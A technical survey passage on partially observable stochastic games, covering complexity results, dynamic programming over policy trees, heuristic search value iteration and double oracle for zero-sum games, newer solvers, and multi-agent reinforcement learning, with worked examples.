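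Chatterjee and Doyen also correct a result from 2009, when Gripon and Serre published a proof that a player who randomises without seeing which action is picked needs to remember only which states are possible, even if both players have partial information. Exponential memory would then have been enough. The result fails because a game can require player 1 to play every action twice in a row. A player who can't see which action was picked can meet this requirement only by not randomising, and then needs as much memory as any deterministic player.

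Agents in a POSG normally remember their own actions as part of their histories, and for such agents the exponential bound is correct. Deciding whether player 1 can win with probability 1 is then EXP-complete if only player 1 lacks information. If both lack information, the problem is complete for 2-EXP, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

Some goals concern what happens forever, such as answering every request that arrives. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) studies a general form of such goals. Whether player 1 can achieve one with probability 1 is undecidable if policies may use unlimited memory. If player 1's memory has to be finite and player 2 sees everything, the problem is EXP-complete. If both players have partial information and finite memory, the paper leaves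 open whether any algorithm can solve the problem.

### Worst cases and particular problems

The table below lists the main results on computation. The finite-horizon results for POMDPs and teams assume a horizon shorter than the number of states.

| Question | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent in an MDP earn a given amount? | Finite | P-complete |
| Can an agent in a POMDP earn a given amount? | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
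| Can a team of two or more earn a given amount? | Finite | NEXP-complete |
| What is the value of a two-player zero-sum game? | Finite | Exponential time is enough |
| Can a team of two or more guarantee each member a positive reward against an equally large team? | Finite | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |
| Can it do so if the other team also needs positive rewards? | Finite | The same, for teams of any size |
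| What is a Nash equilibrium? | Finite | PPAD-hard |
| Can an agent in a POMDP earn a given amount? | Infinite | Undecidable, even with discounting |
| What is the approximate discounted value of a POMDP? | Infinite | Computable to any precision |
| What is the approximate highest probability of reaching a goal in a POMDP? | Infinite | Not computable, even to within 1/3 |
| Can player 1 reach a goal with probability 1 if player 2 sees everything? | Infinite | EXP-complete |
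| Can player 1 do so if both have partial information and remember their actions? | Infinite | 2-EXP-complete |

These results describe the hardest problems of each kind, so a particular problem may be much easier. The tiling games are hard because the agents have to remember every bit of a long position, whereas the rescuers only need to remember how many of their signals indicated each door. The hard games can also have extreme rewards. In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's version, the penalty for a wrong pair of tiles is about 4.4 trillion times the reward for a correct pair if the board's sides are about a million squares long.

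A problem in an easy class can also be too large to solve. Planning for a team that sees the whole state takes time polynomial in the size of the input, but the input has to list every joint action. Garrido-Merchán calculates that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

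## Dynamic programming over policy trees

Even small games have too many policy trees to list them all and search the payoff table. Bernstein and colleagues instead build the trees one step at a time and discard useless ones along the way, so that longer trees never contain them. Their method was the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for general POSGs. It combines an older idea from POMDP planning, discarding plans that are not the best for any belief about the state, with one from game theory, discarding strategies that are not the best for any belief about what the other players will do.

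### Extending and removing trees

The algorithm works backwards from the last step, where each tree is a single action. At each earlier step, an agent with $|Q_i|$ trees gets $|A_i|\,|Q_i|^{|O_i|}$ new ones, one for each combination of a first action and an assignment of existing trees to observations. For each new tree $q_i$, the algorithm uses the values of the shorter trees to compute $V_i(s,q_i,q_{-i})$, the agent's expected reward in every state $s$ and against every combination $q_{-i}$ of the other agents' trees.

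The agent knows neither the state nor the others' trees, so its belief $b$ is a probability distribution over both. The algorithm can remove a tree if, for every such belief, the agent has another tree that does at least as well. A linear program tests this for a tree $q_i$:

$$\max_{b,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,q_{-i}} b(s,q_{-i})\,\big[V_i(s,q_i,q_{-i}) - V_i(s,q,q_{-i})\big] \ge \delta \quad \text{for every other tree } q \text{ of agent } i,$$

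where the probabilities in $b$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The program looks for the belief at which $q_i$ beats all the alternatives by the largest margin $\delta$. If the largest margin is not positive, the tree can go. This happens exactly when some random mixture of the agent's other trees does at least as well as $q_i$ in every state and against every combination of the others' trees.

For example, suppose the rescuers competing for a bounty have one step left and each has an extra option. The first can wait outside for a guaranteed reward of 2. The second can phone a doctor, which earns the second 6 if the first is waiting outside to show the doctor in, and nothing otherwise. The table gives the first rescuer's rewards.

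| First rescuer | Victim left, second goes left | Victim left, second goes right | Victim left, second phones | Victim right, second goes left | Victim right, second goes right | Victim right, second phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Go right** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Toss a coin between the doors** | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| **Wait** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

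The algorithm removes waiting because tossing a coin to choose a door earns at least 2.5 on average in every column. Neither door alone is always better than waiting, since it may be the wrong one. Phoning passes the test at first, because it earns 6 and entering a door earns only 5 if the first rescuer is certain to wait and the victim is equally likely to be behind either door. Once waiting is gone, phoning never earns anything, so the algorithm removes it too. Because removing one agent's trees can make another's useless, the algorithm keeps returning to each agent until it can't remove any more trees.

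### What the remaining trees are good for

A strategy is very weakly dominated if some mixture of the player's other strategies does at least as well against everything the other players might do, even if it never does better. Bernstein and colleagues prove that their algorithm performs iterated elimination of very weakly dominated strategies on the full payoff table without constructing the table.

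The proof starts with a long tree that contains a shorter tree the algorithm has removed. Replacing the shorter tree with the mixture that dominates it gives a randomised policy that does at least as well as the long tree. Since agents in a POSG have perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem turns this policy into a mixture of deterministic trees, so the long tree is very weakly dominated. Removing a short tree early therefore saves a lot of work. With two actions and two observations, eight two-step trees produce 128 three-step trees, but seven produce only 98.

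For a team, whose agents share one reward, the algorithm finds an optimal joint policy. Replacing a removed tree with the mixture that dominates it can't lower that reward, so at least one optimal joint policy always remains. After the last extension, the planner computes the expected reward of each remaining combination of trees from the initial distribution $b_0$ and picks the best.

When the agents' interests conflict, the algorithm only produces a smaller game, and someone still has to find an equilibrium of it. Every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original, because no agent can do better by switching to a removed tree. But the algorithm may eliminate some of the original equilibria. If the first agent gets the same reward from two trees, the algorithm may remove either one, even if one would give the second agent 10 and the other 0.

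A test that removes only strictly worse trees can still discard good ones, because a good tree can contain a terrible plan for a situation that the tree prevents. Removing that plan also removes the tree. Bernstein and colleagues leave open whether a version of their algorithm can eliminate only strictly dominated strategies.

### The broadcast-channel test

Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on the channel problem described earlier, in which the two nodes' buffers refill with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The model has five states, and each node has two actions and two observations. They compared the algorithm with a brute-force version that builds the same trees but never removes any. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, brute force completed three steps and dynamic programming completed four, keeping about 1% of the four-step trees.

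The next table shows how the savings accumulate. The numbers of trees kept come from *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2009), and the numbers of trees built follow from them.

| Steps | All possible trees per node | Trees built per node | Trees kept per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 800 | 300 |
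| 5 | about 2.1 billion | 180,000 | out of memory |

At the fifth step, the algorithm would have to evaluate 32.4 billion pairs of trees in each state. Removing trees delays this rapid growth by one step but doesn't prevent it, as expected for a NEXP-hard problem.

When both buffers start full, the best pair of four-step trees earns 3.89 out of a possible 4. The nodes can earn this much without reacting to their observations. Suppose the first node sends, then the second, and then the first twice more. The first two messages certainly get through. By the third step, the first node's buffer has had two chances to refill and is full with probability 0.99, and at the fourth step it is full with probability 0.9. The total is $1 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.9 = 3.89$. The channel problem shows how many trees the algorithm can remove, but it is therefore a weak test of whether a planner can coordinate agents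 who must respond to private observations.

### Keeping fewer trees

Kumar and Zilberstein save memory by also removing trees that are only slightly useful. Their method keeps a tree only if, at some belief, it beats the trees already kept by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Each round of pruning lowers an agent's value by at most $\epsilon$ at any belief, but these losses add up over the steps.

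Depending on the order in which it considers the trees, the method may keep more than it needs. For example, it may keep two specialised trees and then a third that is nearly as good as both, although the third alone would have been enough. An improved version therefore goes back over the kept trees, looks for groups it could remove, and restores any tree whose removal would break the error bound.

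On the broadcast channel problem, Kumar and Zilberstein limited each node to 30 trees and raised $\epsilon$ until the trees fit within that limit. Both versions matched the exact algorithm up to four steps and could run for 100. Over 100 steps, the improved version earned 82.10, the simpler one 73.10 and random play 48.39.

With the fixed schedule, if the first node keeps sending after the first four steps, the nodes earn 9.29 in ten steps, the same as with either version of the method. Over 100 steps they earn 90.29, considerably more than with either version. According to *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, newer planners reach 90.76. A schedule can match this if the second node also sends at steps 34, 66 and 99, by which time its buffer has probably refilled.

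For teams, Kumar and Zilberstein combine their pruning with memory-bounded dynamic programming, an earlier method that estimates which beliefs are likely to arise and keeps only the best trees for those. They tested the combination on a problem with 100 states, four actions and five observations, in which two agents push boxes into a goal area. An earlier memory-bounded planner stored 11,664 pairs of trees and achieved a reward of 278 over 50 steps. The new planner stored at most 2,500 pairs, nearly four fifths fewer, and achieved a reward of 268, about 4% lower. Results from the next methods show that both planners were far from the optimum.

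### Planning forwards

Dynamic programming from the last step backwards has to cover every belief, including those that can't arise from the actual starting point. Bernstein and colleagues named forward search as an important open problem. In *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) plan forwards for teams by solving a series of small Bayesian games, one for each step. In each game, the planner chooses an action for every history an agent might have at that step. It then uses these choices to compute the probabilities of the histories in the next game.

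A complete solution requires the future value of each action, which is the hard part of the original problem. Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues use an estimate instead. One such estimate, QMDP, assumes that the agents will see the true state from the next step onwards. It is easy to compute but assigns no value to gathering information. If the rescuers could either listen again for a reward of −1 or wait for a reward of 0, QMDP would always rate waiting higher, because it assumes that they will soon know where the victim is. The resulting policies are only locally optimal, and only relative to the estimate.

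In return, the method can handle much larger problems than earlier methods could, as Emery-Montemerlo (2005) reports in *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams*. The thesis also treats similar histories alike to save time, and uses the method to control real robots.

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) presents a planner that searches forwards more thoroughly. It fixes one action for one group of histories at a time and can return to other promising partial plans later. To keep the search manageable, the planner limits agents' memory to at most their last three observations and discards partial plans that lag behind, so it may miss the best policy. A second algorithm computes an upper bound on the value of any policy by solving an easier problem in which the agents learn the true state from time to time.

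In the box-pushing problem, Koops and colleagues' policy earns 1,209.8 over 50 steps, more than four times as much as the policies from the 2009 planners. Over 100 steps, their policy earns 2,433.5 and the upper bound is 2,453.4, so it is within 1% of the optimum. The results are less conclusive on a small grid where two agents try to meet. Over 50 steps, the best known policy earns 40.49 and the upper bound is 47.21. Koops and colleagues' planner does worse than that policy. They think this is because good policies require actions with poor short-term results.

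The planner in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* chooses the agents' decision rules one after another, which is particularly useful for larger teams. Given one hour on a single processor core, it found ten-step policies for seven recycling robots, while a version that chose all rules at once did not finish two steps. Each choice takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, but that size can grow exponentially with the horizon.

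All these forward planners rely on the agents sharing a reward. The next two approaches also apply when rewards differ, because they simplify the model itself.

### Using the structure of the model

In many problems, only a small part of the world directly affects a given agent. A traffic light, for example, affects the cars on adjacent roads, and lights further away matter to it only through the traffic they send. *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling) uses this to shrink the problem of finding one agent's best response to the others' fixed policies.

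They describe the state by several variables and give each agent a local state, which contains the variables that affect its rewards and observations. Everything else matters only through its influence on the local state. If $u$ stands for the outside variables and actions that directly affect a local variable $m$, then the probability of the next value $m'$ is

$$P(m' \mid \ell, a_i, d) = \sum_u P(m' \mid \ell, a_i, u)\; I(u \mid d),$$

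where $\ell$ is the local state, $d$ is the part of the local history that helps to predict $u$, and $I$ is the influence. For the traffic light, $u$ could be whether a neighbouring light was green, and $d$ could be the recent arrivals of cars. The agent no longer has to track everything that its neighbours have seen, and it can solve its local problem as an ordinary POMDP.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best response in this smaller model has the same value as in the full game. In some cases, the influence is very simple. If two agents affect each other only through a bonus for both completing a task, each needs to know only the probability that the other will complete it.

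The method loses no reward if the influence is exact, but it doesn't always reduce computation. Computing the influence can be hard, and $d$ may grow with time. If the agents are closely connected, every local state may have to include the whole world. The paper has no experiments, but Oliehoek and colleagues cite earlier work on a narrower class of team problems, where searching through influences instead of policies made optimal planning much faster.

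Lifting takes advantage of interchangeable agents. In *Lifting Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Karabulut and Braun divide the agents into groups and plan for one representative of each. Their version of the dynamic programming algorithm extends and removes trees once per group instead of once per agent. Agents in a group must have the same actions, observations and rewards, and swapping what two of them do or observe must not change any probability or reward. They must also act on the world independently, so that the probabilities split into one factor per agent and the rewards into one term per agent.

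With $N$ agents in $K$ groups, the size of the transition model falls from the order of $|S|^2 |A_i|^N |O_i|^N$ to $K |S|^2 |A_i|^K |O_i|^K$. Karabulut and Braun's example is a medical system of 320,000 microscopic agents in five groups, with 32 states, and two actions and two observations per agent. The number of entries in the full model would have 192,663 digits, whereas the lifted model needs about 5.2 million entries.

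This is a calculation of model size, and Karabulut and Braun have not yet tested the algorithm in simulations. The independence condition also excludes many problems in which coordination matters. Even the two rescuers, who look interchangeable, generally don't meet it. If their shared reward is the sum of one term per rescuer, then 10 for two correct choices means 5 each, and −10 for two wrong ones means −5 each. One correct and one wrong choice must then add up to 0, so lifting would work only if splitting up carried no penalty.

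## Two-player zero-sum games and bounds on their value

Influence-based abstraction and lifting make planning easier by shrinking the model. In a two-player game with exactly opposed rewards, a planner can use the reward structure instead. Such a game has a single value. Any policy for player 1 gives a lower bound on this value, which is what the policy earns against the best possible opponent. Any policy for player 2 gives an upper bound, which is the most player 1 can earn against it.

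In matching pennies, for example, a first player who shows heads with probability 0.6 loses at most 0.2 on average, and a second player who shows heads with probability 0.5 loses nothing on average, so the value lies between −0.2 and 0. In a POSG, a program can compute such a bound by fixing one player's policy and solving the POMDP that the other player faces. A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of the value, and neither policy's exploitability can exceed the gap between the bounds. General-sum games have no such measure of progress, because their equilibria can have different payoffs.

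### When one player sees everything

The method works best in one-sided POSGs, where only player 1 lacks full information. This model suits a defender who wants a plan that works even against the best-informed attacker. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP algorithm, to these games with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon.

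In a small game of this type, a guard looks for a thief in two rooms. At each step the guard searches one room, while the thief decides which room to be in at the next step. If the thief is in the room being searched, the guard always succeeds in the left room but only half the time in the right room, which is cluttered. Catching the thief earns the guard 1 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. The guard's belief $b$ is the probability that the thief is in the left room.

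The value of such a game is a convex function of player 1's belief. To see why, fix any policy for the guard. The thief knows which room they start in, so they can choose the best response separately for each room. If the policy guarantees the guard $x$ when the thief starts on the left and $y$ when the thief starts on the right, it guarantees $bx + (1-b)y$ overall, which is linear in $b$. At each belief, the value of the game is the most that any policy guarantees, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In this game it is

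$$V(b) = \max(0.75 + 0.25\,b,\;\; 0.875 - 0.125\,b).$$

The guard should search the left room first if $b$ is above 1/3 and the right room first if it is below. This argument depends on the thief knowing the starting room. A thief who didn't know it would need one response for both rooms, and the guarantee of a fixed policy would no longer be linear in $b$.

HSVI stores the lower bound as a set of vectors, each listing what one policy of player 1 guarantees in every state. The bound's value at a belief is the highest that any vector gives there. The upper bound is stored as a set of points, each pairing a belief with a number that the value there can't exceed. Because the value is convex, it also can't rise above a straight line between two such points, so the upper bound is the lower edge of the region that the points enclose.

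The first vector comes from a policy that acts at random, which guarantees the guard 0.846 if the thief starts on the left and 0.769 if the thief starts on the right. The first points come from an easier game in which player 1 also sees the state. A guard who always saw the thief would earn 1 if the thief started on the left and 0.909 if the thief started on the right.

### One backup by hand

To improve the bounds at a belief, HSVI solves a small game that covers one step and uses the current bound as the value of everything afterwards. For a bound $V$, the result is

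$$[HV](b) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{a_1} \Big[ \sum_{s,a_2} b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\,R(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a_1,\pi_2)\; V(b') \Big].$$

Player 2's policy for the step, $\pi_2$, can depend on the state. It affects the rewards and $b'$, the belief player 1 should hold after taking $a_1$ and observing $o$. A linear program solves this game. Its solution also gives how player 1 should randomise now and which stored policies to follow after each observation, so player 1 can carry out the plan without knowing $\pi_2$.

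Suppose the guard starts with $b = 0.5$, where the lower bound is 0.808 and the upper bound is 0.955. Both bounds are lowest at $b = 0$, so in both small games the thief goes to the right room. If the search fails, the future is worth $0.9 \times 0.769 = 0.692$ under the lower bound and $0.9 \times 0.909 = 0.818$ under the upper bound.

| Guard's search | Using the lower bound | Using the upper bound |
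|---|---|---|
| **Left room** | $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.692 = 0.846$ | $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.818 = 0.909$ |
| **Right room** | $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.692 = 0.769$ | $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.818 = 0.864$ |

Searching the left room is better in both columns, so the new bounds are 0.846 and 0.909. The gap has shrunk from 0.147 to 0.063, and the true value, 0.875, lies between the bounds. The algorithm adds the point (0.5, 0.909) to the upper bound. It adds the vector (1, 0.692), which corresponds to the policy of searching left once and then at random, to the lower bound. This vector also improves the lower bound at every other belief above 1/3.

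Horák and colleagues prove that repeating the backup at all beliefs would converge to the value, as it does for stochastic games with a visible state. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the algorithm has to choose at which beliefs to perform it.

### Choosing the next belief and stopping

HSVI chooses beliefs by simulating play in which both players are optimistic, with player 1 acting as if the upper bound were correct and player 2 as if the lower bound were. At each step, the algorithm considers every pair of an action by player 1 and an observation that could follow. For each pair, it takes the amount by which the gap between the bounds at the resulting belief exceeds a tolerance and multiplies it by the pair's probability. It continues with the pair that gives the largest product. When no next belief has a gap above the tolerance, the algorithm goes back along the path and performs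 a backup at each belief it visited.

In the example, the simulated guard searches left and the thief goes right, so an unsuccessful search leads to the belief $b = 0$. A single backup at that belief adds a policy that starts by searching the right room. Always going right is no longer the thief's best reply, because the lower bound is now lowest at $b = 1/3$. The thief also goes left with probability 1/3 in an equilibrium.

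The tolerance after $t$ steps is

$$\rho(t) = \epsilon\,\gamma^{-t} - \sum_{i=1}^{t} 2DK\gamma^{-i},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the precision we want at the start, $K$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total rewards, and $D$ is a small distance. The first term grows because discounting makes later errors matter less. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it is 2.8 after 20 steps and over 100 after 90.

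The second term deals with a problem that POMDPs don't have. Player 2 can lead the search to a new belief right next to a finished one by changing their policy very slightly, and could do so forever. The stricter tolerance ensures that a backup also finishes all beliefs within distance $D$. Only finitely many beliefs can be at least $D$ apart, so the search must end. $D$ must be small enough for the tolerance to keep growing. The algorithm stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most $\epsilon$.

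Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on games scaled so that their values span 100 points, and required a gap of at most 1. The largest game, in which three defenders guard two zones that an intruder has to cross, had 4,656 states and 121,239 transitions. The algorithm solved it within 27 minutes. Removing one defender reduced the game to 964 states, but solving it took 3.5 hours because the remaining defender in the first zone had to randomise more carefully. In a game where two pursuers chase an evader on a grid, the solution time grew exponentially with the grid's width, from 9 seconds for three columns to 3.5 hours for six. In patrolling games with 13 locations and an attack that takes four steps, the algorithm reached the required gap within ten hours in only 60% of cases.

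*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020; journal version 2023) adds a way to derive policies from approximate value functions. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* extends HSVI to undiscounted one-sided games in which player 1 incurs a loss at every step until play reaches a target.

### When both players lack information

If the thief can't see the guard either, each player has to think about what the other believes, so the guard's belief about the thief is no longer enough. Horák and Bosanský (2019), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, study a case without this difficulty. Each player sees only their own private state, and both receive the same observations about the two states. For example, the guard and the thief might each know only their own room, while both hear every footstep.

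Because the observations are public, each player can work out what the other believes. The value then depends on player 1's belief about player 2's state and player 2's belief about player 1's state. It is convex in player 1's belief and concave in player 2's, since better information helps player 1 raise the value and player 2 lower it. A version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) closely approximates the value of games with hundreds of states.

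Without public observations, a solver can use the occupancy state, the joint distribution over the hidden state and both players' histories. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, proposed this for zero-sum games in general, and Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, turned it into a working solver. They split the probability of each pair of histories into two factors:

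$$\xi(h_1,h_2) = m_1(h_1)\; c_1(h_2 \mid h_1).$$

Let $m_1$ be the distribution over player 1's histories, and $c_1$ the conditional distribution over player 2's histories given each of player 1's. If $c_1$ is fixed, the value is concave in $m_1$, for a reason similar to that for the guard and the thief. Against a fixed policy of player 2, player 1 can respond separately to each history, so player 1's best result is linear in $m_1$. Player 2 chooses the policy that minimizes this result, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. With the roles swapped, the same argument shows that the value is convex in the distribution over player 2's histories.

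This shape alone is not enough for a solver, because it says nothing about what happens when $c_1$ changes, and $c_1$ can take infinitely many values. Delage and colleagues therefore also prove a limit on how fast the value can change. Without discounting, if $n$ steps remain, then

$$|V(\xi) - V(\xi')| \le \tfrac{n}{2}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\lVert \xi - \xi' \rVert_1,$$

where the last factor adds up the differences between all entries of the two distributions. With two steps left and rewards between −1 and 1, occupancy states whose entries differ by a total of 0.01 differ in value by at most 0.02. A bound at one occupancy state therefore gives a slightly looser bound at its neighbours.

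Cunha and colleagues' convexity result gives another way to carry values over. It also holds for teams and for Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a policy first.

A solver can have the correct value of every occupancy state and still produce a bad policy. Delage and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step version of matching pennies, in which player 1 chooses a side first and player 2 then chooses without seeing it. If player 1 has chosen at random, every choice by player 2 is equally good at the second step, including always showing heads. But if player 1 expected this, they would also show heads and win every time. To avoid such mistakes, the solver stores with each bound a complete policy for the remaining steps and what that policy guarantees. When the two bounds at the start are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the stored policies form an approximate equilibrium, in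 which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating.

The solver provably reaches any positive $\epsilon$ in finite time, even in infinite-horizon games if they are discounted. But the limit on the number of rounds depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the space of occupancy states, and this number grows very quickly with the number of steps.

Delage and colleagues compared HSVI with two methods for game trees, the sequence form and CFR+ (a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation). Several of the test games are team problems with the second agent's reward reversed. In the channel problem, for instance, the second node tries to minimise the number of messages that get through. The table gives the time each method took to reduce the gap to 1% of the range of possible total rewards, or the gap remaining after one hour.

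| Game | Steps | HSVI | Sequence form | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 3 | 27 seconds | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Channel | 4 | 4.4% | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |
| Competitive tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | No result |
| Competitive tiger | 5 | 53.3% | No result | No result |

The sequence form is much faster as long as it can handle the whole tree within the time limit. HSVI still provides bounds when the tree is too large, although a gap of 53.3% is of little practical use. These games are also much smaller than the one-sided ones, with only two to four states.

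### Growing a restricted game

The double oracle method also bounds the value from above and below, but it works directly with policies instead of beliefs or occupancy states. It starts with a few deterministic policies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to these. For each player, it then computes a best response to the other's equilibrium policy, chosen from all policies, and adds it to the restricted game. The two best responses also give a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game. When neither improves on the restricted equilibrium, the bounds meet and the method stops.

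Delage and colleagues note that the exploitability of HSVI's policies falls much as it does with double oracle. Both methods collect policies for each player until they have enough to support an equilibrium, but double oracle adds deterministic policies, whereas HSVI adds policies that can randomise at each step.

For example, suppose two players each secretly enter a 20-digit binary code, one digit per step, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the codes match. A POSG can describe this game with about 40 states, because the state only has to record the step and whether the codes have matched so far. In the only equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin for each digit. As a mixture of deterministic policies, this gives each of the 1,048,576 codes equal probability. Double oracle adds at most one code per player in each round, so it needs about a million rounds to find the exact equilibrium.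 A good approximation is easy to find, because player 2 can limit its expected loss to 0.01 by choosing uniformly among 100 codes.

Zhang and Sandholm prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in POSGs, no matter how it chooses among multiple equilibria of the restricted game or multiple best responses. For game trees, their exponential bound holds only if these choices are the worst possible.

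### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Newer solvers return to occupancy states and try to reduce the computation each backup needs. A player can't compute the occupancy state during play, so Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, give each player an occupancy set instead. The set contains every occupancy state consistent with the player's own rules, whatever the opponent has done. A player can always work out this set and plan for its worst member. The actual occupancy state is the only one in both players' sets.

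To find the values, they use point-based value iteration, which performs backups at a growing sample of occupancy states. The value has the form

$$V(\xi) = \max_{\Gamma} \sum_{h_2} \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_{s,h_1} \xi(s,h_1,h_2)\,\alpha(s,h_1).$$

Each set $\Gamma$ belongs to one plan for player 1, and its vectors $\alpha$ describe player 2's possible responses. Player 2 picks the most damaging response after each of their histories, and player 1 picks the plan that does best against these responses. In a one-sided game, player 2's history reveals $s$ and $h_1$, so each minimum is a number multiplied by a probability. The formula then becomes a maximum of linear functions, as for the guard.

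With $n$ steps and rewards of at most $m$ in size, the exploitability of the resulting policy is at most

$$4m\delta\,\big(1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots + n\gamma^{n-1}\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest distance from a situation that can arise to the nearest one in the sample, where a situation is what player 2 can infer about the state and player 1's history. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 over five steps, with rewards of at most 1 and hardly any discounting, $\delta$ must be below 0.0002. Measured exploitability is usually much lower than the guarantee suggests. At seven steps, the most heavily pruned version had an exploitability of at most 0.04 in all five games tested, while HSVI ran out of time on all of them and CFR+ ran out of memory on four. However, pruning both the vectors and the sample can invalidate the guarantee. The solver also did badly in some pursuit games.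 In one with only four steps, the exploitability was 6 for the best version and 95 for the worst.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, speed up the backup by choosing player 1's decision rule first and player 2's afterwards, as an earlier planner did for teams. This gives player 2 no unfair advantage, because player 2 learns only the probabilities of player 1's actions. In matching pennies, for example, it doesn't help to know that the other player is tossing a fair coin. Two smaller linear programs replace one large one, which made the solver up to 26.6 times as fast. The solver was slower on some short games, and its policies in competitive tiger were slightly more exploitable (0.08 instead of 0.06 at seven steps).

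*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, October 2026) presents a solver that keeps only one current policy per player. The solver follows the occupancy states that these policies lead to, computes a better decision rule for each player at every step, and mixes a little of that rule into the player's current policy. The small steps matter because a player who switched completely to the best response in matching pennies would keep alternating between heads and tails. The policies provably converge to an equilibrium if the updates are exact and the solver explores enough.

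The next table compares the three solvers on games with ten steps. The first two columns of results come from the paper on the sequential solver and the last from the paper on conservative policy iteration. Each cell gives the time in seconds, followed by the exploitability.

| Game | Approximate value | 2025 solver | Sequential solver | Conservative policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 0.18 | Out of time | 1,377; 0.05 | 100; 0.01 |
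| Recycling robots | 0.6 | 23,798; 0.05 | 1,616; 0.00 | 505; 0.07 |
| Adversarial tiger | −2.0 | 7,648; 0.05 | 287; 0.02 | 824; 0.24 |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the two papers use different settings. For adversarial tiger, the second paper reports 956 seconds and an exploitability of 0.18 for the 2025 solver. That paper doesn't test the sequential solver, whose policies are less exploitable in two of the three games.

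Conservative policy iteration can handle far more steps than the other solvers. On the channel problem with 100 steps, it took 32 minutes to find policies with an exploitability of 0.03, in a game whose value is 1.06. CFR+ took 2.8 hours and reached 0.2, even though it treated equivalent histories alike to reduce computation. The recycling robots problem was too hard to solve well with 100 steps, and the exploitability was 0.68 in a game whose value is about 4.9. Both games have only four states, about a thousandth as many as the largest one-sided game that HSVI solved in 2017.

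## Learning policies from simulated play

The planning methods described so far require the model's probabilities, and most can only handle small games. A larger problem may be available only as a simulator, a program that shows what happens when the agents act. Agents can then use reinforcement learning, in which they play many episodes (complete runs of the game) and shift their policies towards the actions that led to more reward.

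### Learning while others learn

An agent can treat the others as part of its environment only while their policies stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán stresses that when all agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing. This non-stationarity invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning.

In the example of the two rescuers, suppose the penalty for splitting up is 20, the first rescuer follows its signal and the second always goes left, which earns them −7. The first learns from simulated play that it should always go left too, and the second learns that it should follow its signal. Each is right as long as the other doesn't change. If both switch at once, they only swap roles and still earn −7, and they may go on swapping forever. If each rescuer instead moves only 1% of the way towards its best response in every round, both end up always going left and earn 0.

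### Training with extra information

A simulator usually gives access to the hidden state and every agent's observations. "Centralised training with decentralised execution" uses this information during training but produces policies that need only an agent's own history. In a common version, called actor-critic, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates future reward. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. The critic can use everything in the simulator because it isn't needed after training.

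In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) study when extra information during training helps. One popular method trains an expert that sees the state, then trains a student to imitate it from observations alone. This can fail even if the observations are informative. For example, if the expert can see the victim, it walks straight to the correct door, so a student who copies it never learns to listen first. Imitation works efficiently under a condition that covers problems where recent observations identify the state.

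A critic's values can also be misleading. A rescuer who has heard five signals from the left has better prospects than one who has heard none, but a critic given only the victim's location assigns both the same value. Cai and colleagues therefore base the critic on the agent's belief, which they learn using the simulator's states.

### How much memory is enough

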